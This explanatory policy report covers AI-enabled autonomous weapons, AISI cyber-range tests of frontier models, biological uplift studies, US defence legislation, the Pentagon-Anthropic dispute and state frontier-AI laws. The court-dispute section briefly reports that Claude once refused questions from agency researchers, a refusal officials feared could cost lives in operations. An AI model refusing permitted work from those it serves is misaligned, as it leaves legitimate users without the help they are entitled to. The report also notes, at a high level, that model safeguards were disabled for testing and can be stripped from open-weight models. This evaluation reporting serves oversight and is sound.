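# How governments respond to AI-enabled weapons and cyber threats, and how they can be persuaded to act before a catastrophe

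## What are the threats, and what can a government do about them?

Lawmakers have focused mostly on three of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) affects national security. Armed forces use it in weapons that pick out and attack targets on their own. Attackers use it to find flaws in software and break into computer networks. It may also help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Governments worry about these uses partly because of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential services. No AI system is known to have contributed to a disaster of that size.

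The concern about hacking and biology centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. With suitable software, they can also operate a computer unattended for hours.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon strikes when the two match. The person who launched it may not know what it will hit, or when or where, according to the Turkish outlet A News in its account of the treaty talks on these weapons. A remotely piloted drone does not meet the definition if its operator decides on each strike. Some weapons that meet the definition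 use no AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, on the market since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source.

The best-known reported case comes from Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone in that mode. Much of the evidence on autonomous weapons is similarly incomplete. Armies field weapons with autonomous functions, but an outsider who examines a strike can seldom tell whether a person approved it. A News notes that public information often doesn't show how much humans were involved.

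A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike has trouble complying with international humanitarian law, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminal organizations could acquire such weapons.

### AI that finds and exploits software flaws

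Governments run their own experiments on AI hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their developers release them. One of its main tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with some access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets several attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. That many tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

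The first complete run appears in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, finished three attempts out of ten and averaged 22 steps; Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. The Decoder then reported a first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in May AISI published new figures for both models in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

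| Model | Complete runs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models whose scores differ by three runs or fewer. The change from no complete runs to several is harder to attribute to luck, especially since the average number of steps also rose. But the simulated company was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

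AISI responded by building a harder simulation, Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps and a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

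Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield at the start. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

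Safeguards matter less once anyone can download a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal parameters, so users can remove the refusals and run the models where nobody monitors them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On the 32-step attack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before it, at roughly half the price per run. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

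Hacking with AI also happens outside laboratories. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

### AI that helps someone make a biological weapon

The evidence on biological threats is thinner and mixed. Researchers look for uplift, the added ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person compared with other available tools. They make this comparison because a great deal of information about biology is already on the internet.

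*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in December 2025 two scientists at RAND, an American think-tank, showed that commercially available models could assist with the hardest stage of assembling the genetic material of poliovirus. It also gives scores on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology: leading experts averaged 22%, novices with an LLM 28%, and the latest models without a human 55% to 61%. So the novices used only part of the models' ability. A high score also doesn't show that a person or model could make an experiment work in a laboratory.

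*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 used frontier LLMs and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

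Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). The LLM group did better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

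The trial's main weakness is that this range is so wide, running from a modest hindrance to a large help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. So few people finished in either group that, even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It also simplified some steps and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it cannot show that anyone could complete such a project alone. It tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

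*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that much of the failure came before any test of manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. A common explanation had been that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing. The 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, which is a reason to expect, but not proof, that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift.

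Studies done entirely on computers show larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity-related tasks than novices with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives that study's sample as 57 novices. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest is a small exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Its results were not statistically significant, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

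### Unlikely, unknown and already occurring

Politicians often hear these threats described as "low-probability" risks, a label that covers quite different situations. For a severe flood on a well-measured river, engineers can use long records to estimate the chance at, say, one in a hundred in a given year, or about one in four over thirty years. A government can plan for and insure against a risk that can be estimated this way.

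Nobody has such records for an AI-assisted biological attack. Its probability depends on how many people would attempt one, whether they could get the materials, how much the models would help and whether the police would notice. The Cambridge trial provides evidence on only one of those factors, for one generation of models. The probability is therefore unknown, and could be tiny or uncomfortably large. Any figure for the expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) rests on judgement.

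Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted hacking already exist, so the uncertainty about them is over their scale. The same technology can pose both familiar and unprecedented threats. Data theft from a badly defended office is an everyday crime, while an AI-run attack that shuts down a country's hospitals has no track record from which to estimate its likelihood. Advocates who use evidence of everyday data theft to argue for measures against such an attack also need to explain why that evidence applies.

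### The tools of government

A *statute*, a law passed by a legislature, is the strongest domestic tool. It can create crimes, fines and duties such as incident reporting, which requires developers to tell a public authority when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. In a federal country, a national statute can also override state laws on the same matter, which American lawyers call preemption. Statutes take a long time to pass and are hard to repeal, which makes them durable but slow to adapt to a technology that changes every few months.

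An *executive order* is quicker. A US president uses it to direct federal agencies, within the powers given by the Constitution and existing statutes, but the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

*Treaties* can apply across borders, but they bind only the states that join them. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify one. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so a few objecting states can hold up an agreement. In November 2026, its members agreed only to two more years of discussion.

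Governments can also use *procurement rules*, which set conditions on what they buy. These rules affect only the firms that want the government's business, which may be a small part of a chatbot company's sales but nearly all of a military drone maker's. Procurement is therefore a more powerful tool for weapons than for software in general.

Governments can also fund research that the market would not pay for. A *research grant* funds the work in advance, so the government bears the loss if the work fails. A *prize* pays only for a result, so it suits goals that judges can check. DARPA, the US defence research agency, awarded prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge to teams whose systems automatically found and repaired software flaws.

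A *public testing institute* such as AISI gives officials evidence of what a model can do, without relying on the developer's word. A ministry or legislature still has to act on that evidence. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced AISI's first trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

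### How a measure becomes law in the United States

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and the leadership sends it to a committee with authority over the subject. The committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a "markup", where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills go no further than committee. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so from January 2027 they will chair the committees and decide which AI bills get a hearing and a markup.

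A bill that survives committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes on it. In the House a simple majority is enough. In the Senate a minority can keep debate going indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Most legislation therefore needs 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party usually has that many seats.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. If their versions differ, they can appoint a conference committee of members from each chamber to negotiate a single version, or party and committee leaders can settle the differences informally. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Any bill unfinished when a two-year Congress ends has to start over.

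An AI bill can fail at any of these points without anyone voting against it. The National Law Review's outlook for the new Congress notes that the Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates. It predicts that AI measures will either need support from both parties or have to be included in bills that Congress must pass.

Members of Congress prefer to pass such measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A sponsor whose measure gets into the NDAA no longer has to find floor time or 60 Senate votes for that measure alone, and a president who dislikes the measure has to veto the whole defence bill to block it. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him within days.

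Legislating through the NDAA has drawbacks. The leaders of the two armed services committees largely control the final negotiations, and they can drop a provision late and in private, even after one chamber has voted for it. Measures related to defence also fit more easily, which favours rules on military AI over rules on commercial developers. Finally, the NDAA can create a research programme or a testing office and set the rules for it, but the money comes from a separate appropriations law, which Congress may pass months later or with less funding than the NDAA authorized.

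## What have legislatures and treaty talks done about AI in weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use. The US Congress has never written into law how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon, and the most detailed US rules are the Pentagon's own.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the type of target, the area and how long the weapon may search. American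 officials told the Geneva arms talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts tanks, but it makes a breach hard to identify. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition.

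Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. They check whether operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, whether it has passed realistic tests and whether lawyers consider it lawful. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive everything except the legal check for urgent military need.

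A defense secretary can rewrite or cancel the directive without asking Congress. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change, so members may learn of it only afterwards. A statute would bind every later secretary until Congress repealed it. Congress would still have to do most of the enforcing, through hearings and the budget, because American courts rarely second-guess the military's choice of weapons.

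### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon fought over a different kind of limit, set by a supplier's contract. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180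 days.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, repeated this position on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The restrictions he described are considerably broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

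Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts reached different results because Congress had defined "supply chain risk" differently in the two laws, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
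|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public comments on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority in Washington concluded instead that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

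The Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Officials feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the statute doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did. The evidence had weaknesses, since Anthropic had by then fixed the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic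 trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

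Until that changes, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may also apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants to do. A company can still refuse to sell, but it now risks being excluded from its customers' defence work as well as its own. Contract terms therefore look like a fragile way to limit autonomous weapons, and anyone who wants lasting limits has more reason to seek them from Congress.

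### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The draft would also turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and add requirements that the Pentagon could not drop on its own.

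Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. Each system would also have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data, comply with the law of armed conflict, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would let Pentagon investigators, at least, reconstruct why a weapon had struck, which the UN panel on Libya could not establish for the Kargu-2. The supervision requirement may achieve less, because one person watching dozens of drones might meet it and still have too little time to stop a mistaken attack.

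The draft sets testing standards and has the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems meet them, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, which matters because software may do well on a test range and then fail when an opponent changes how its vehicles look. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accidents with new weapons may be too rare to show a pattern, and near misses would give engineers more cases to learn from.

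The committee went further on nuclear weapons and proposed a categorical ban on using AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not. This matters because a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and could approve a list of targets that software had drawn up and nobody had time to check.

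Gillibrand's bill was one of several that mostly Democratic members introduced within a few weeks. The committee draft largely follows another, introduced on 8 June by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee. The Republican majority included this language in the base text of the NDAA, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff had separate proposals. The draft's rules on weapons attracted support from both parties, but it is less specific about domestic surveillance, the other subject of Anthropic's dispute, than the bills from Kelly, Slotkin, Schiff and Gillibrand.

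The dispute probably helped prompt these bills. They came about three months after Hegseth's designation and dealt with both uses Anthropic had refused to allow. The timing doesn't prove it, though, and the nuclear proposal, at least, was older. None of the bills had become law by early December.

Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes the House's approach as more favourable to industry and the Senate's as at times more rigid. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists a Senate plan for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems among the differences that negotiators had yet to resolve. The rules on human judgement are not among its examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and negotiators could still weaken or drop the rules. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of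 AI* urged them to keep strong limits in the final bill.

### Where the defence bill stands

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the NDAA, and its leaders had not published a final text. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig reports that committee staff have been negotiating a compromise since then.

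Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December towards a single large bill that could combine temporary government funding with the NDAA. Existing funding runs out on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, quote him as saying the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass if attached to another bill. But Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some key lawmakers feared the NDAA would fail for the first time in decades.

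Sponsors put the AI rules in the NDAA, so the main obstacles to passing them have little to do with AI. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, identifies the central dispute as whether to cut off money for the war with Iran, and members also disagree about the size of the defence budget.

The Senate framework might not be weakened if the bill expires with this Congress on 3 January. Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the framework is based on, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. As chair, he would have more influence over the next draft than he had over this one.

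Meanwhile, the Pentagon set out milestones on 3 December for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be ready by next October under a four-star officer. The department wants Congress to give the command special powers to buy equipment, but support for it in the NDAA is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

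An American statute would not restrain any other country's forces. The international talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The convention is a framework to which members add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

The members decide by consensus. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection defeats it however many states are in favour. The rule gives military powers a reason to stay in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. It also lets them stop others from starting negotiations. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the members sent the subject back to a group of experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*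 reports that the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

The experts have made some progress since then. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in New York in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported it in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Objectors could not block the resolution because the First Committee decides by majority vote, but General Assembly resolutions on disarmament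 do not bind states.

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, urged delegates by video to move towards "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia's procedural objections also forced delegates to cancel several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

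The delegates reached agreement after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some had rejected the word "negotiate", so the final mandate uses "develop", as the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. The new wording postpones the central disagreement, because the experts can draft detailed prohibitions but any member can still refuse to make them binding in 2028.

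Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, the members have agreed for the first time to work on an instrument, but the states that blocked a treaty can still block one.

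### Is existing law enough?

The United States has argued in Geneva for years that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. An attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants is illegal whether a soldier or a computer selects the target. American officials added in a paper for the 2018 talks that autonomy could protect civilians, for example through more precise strikes or munitions that disable themselves after missing their target. On this view, a ban drafted now could rule out weapons that would save lives. In 2021 the US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it said would do much to clarify what the law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour.

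The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, agrees that existing law applies but considers it insufficient. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. States could keep other autonomous weapons, under restrictions. The ICRC's 2021 position paper proposed limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present, and requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene. After the November conference, the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity but that "the imperative to act remains", A News reports.

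Much of the disagreement is about who interprets the general rules. Humanitarian law requires commanders to take precautions in attack, but doesn't specify how closely someone must watch a weapon that searches for its own targets. Under the American approach, each state answers that question for itself, usually in a confidential review. A treaty would give everyone the same answer, and other governments could object when a state departed from it. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to a person's death following from a machine's calculation, however accurate the machine is.

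The Senate committee's draft lies between these positions. It would legally require American forces to maintain human supervision and a means of intervention, much as the ICRC recommends for all forces, but it wouldn't prohibit weapons that target people. A government can therefore accept some of the ICRC's restrictions for its own forces while opposing a treaty that would impose them on everyone.

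A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on its software. States that doubt their rivals would comply have a reason to keep the option of attacking without approval. This is only a limited argument for the voluntary standards the United States prefers, since they are no easier to verify and states can abandon them freely.

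Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. Stop Killer Robots called the convention a dead end in 2021 and wanted the talks to continue elsewhere. Without a consensus rule, a group of willing states could agree on stricter terms and then press others to join. But the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out, and the treaty would not bind them.

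## Which laws address AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse?

Hacking a computer network and making a biological weapon are already crimes in most countries, with or without AI. The newer laws and bills mostly concern the companies an attacker might rely on, namely developers of frontier models and firms that make DNA to order. Three US states and the European Union have enacted rules for frontier developers, but Congress has not. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 leaves cooperation with the federal government voluntary. It asks developers for access to certain models up to 30 days before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

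### The laws already enacted

California was the first state to act, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025)). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The EU's 2024 AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models.

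The California details below come from the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and most of the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's revenue threshold and penalties, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives its reporting deadline. The laws roughly measure a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train it.

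| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
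| Harm threshold | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage | Close to California's | Same as California | No fixed number; "systemic risk" to health, safety, security or society |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Safety framework; incident reports; disclosure statement and fee | California's duties plus a yearly independent audit, disclosure statement and fee | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
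| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

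Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because they are similar and the big developers operate everywhere. The laws work mainly through the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what result would count as too dangerous, and what it would do next. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework but lets it choose the thresholds. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply and still release a risky model, and SB 53 gives the state no power to block the release.

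To make developers' promises more credible, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's bill once had one, but legislators removed it. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

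The definition of catastrophic risk in California and Illinois also leaves out much AI-assisted hacking. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack that a criminal closely directs throughout would generally not count, even if it shut down a country's hospitals. Ordinary data theft is also excluded, because the damage is far below $1 billion. The definition covers biological misuse better, since it includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, whether or not a person directs the model. Like the idea of uplift, it excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

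SB 53's fines are small compared with the revenue of the companies they target, and they apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million. The EU's duties also start at a tenth of the computing-power threshold in the American laws. The AI Act is vague about which risks matter, so a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. Signatories must assess the risks of AI-enabled hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

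### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two committees that received it that day. It would go further than the state laws by having outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough and letting the government stop a model.

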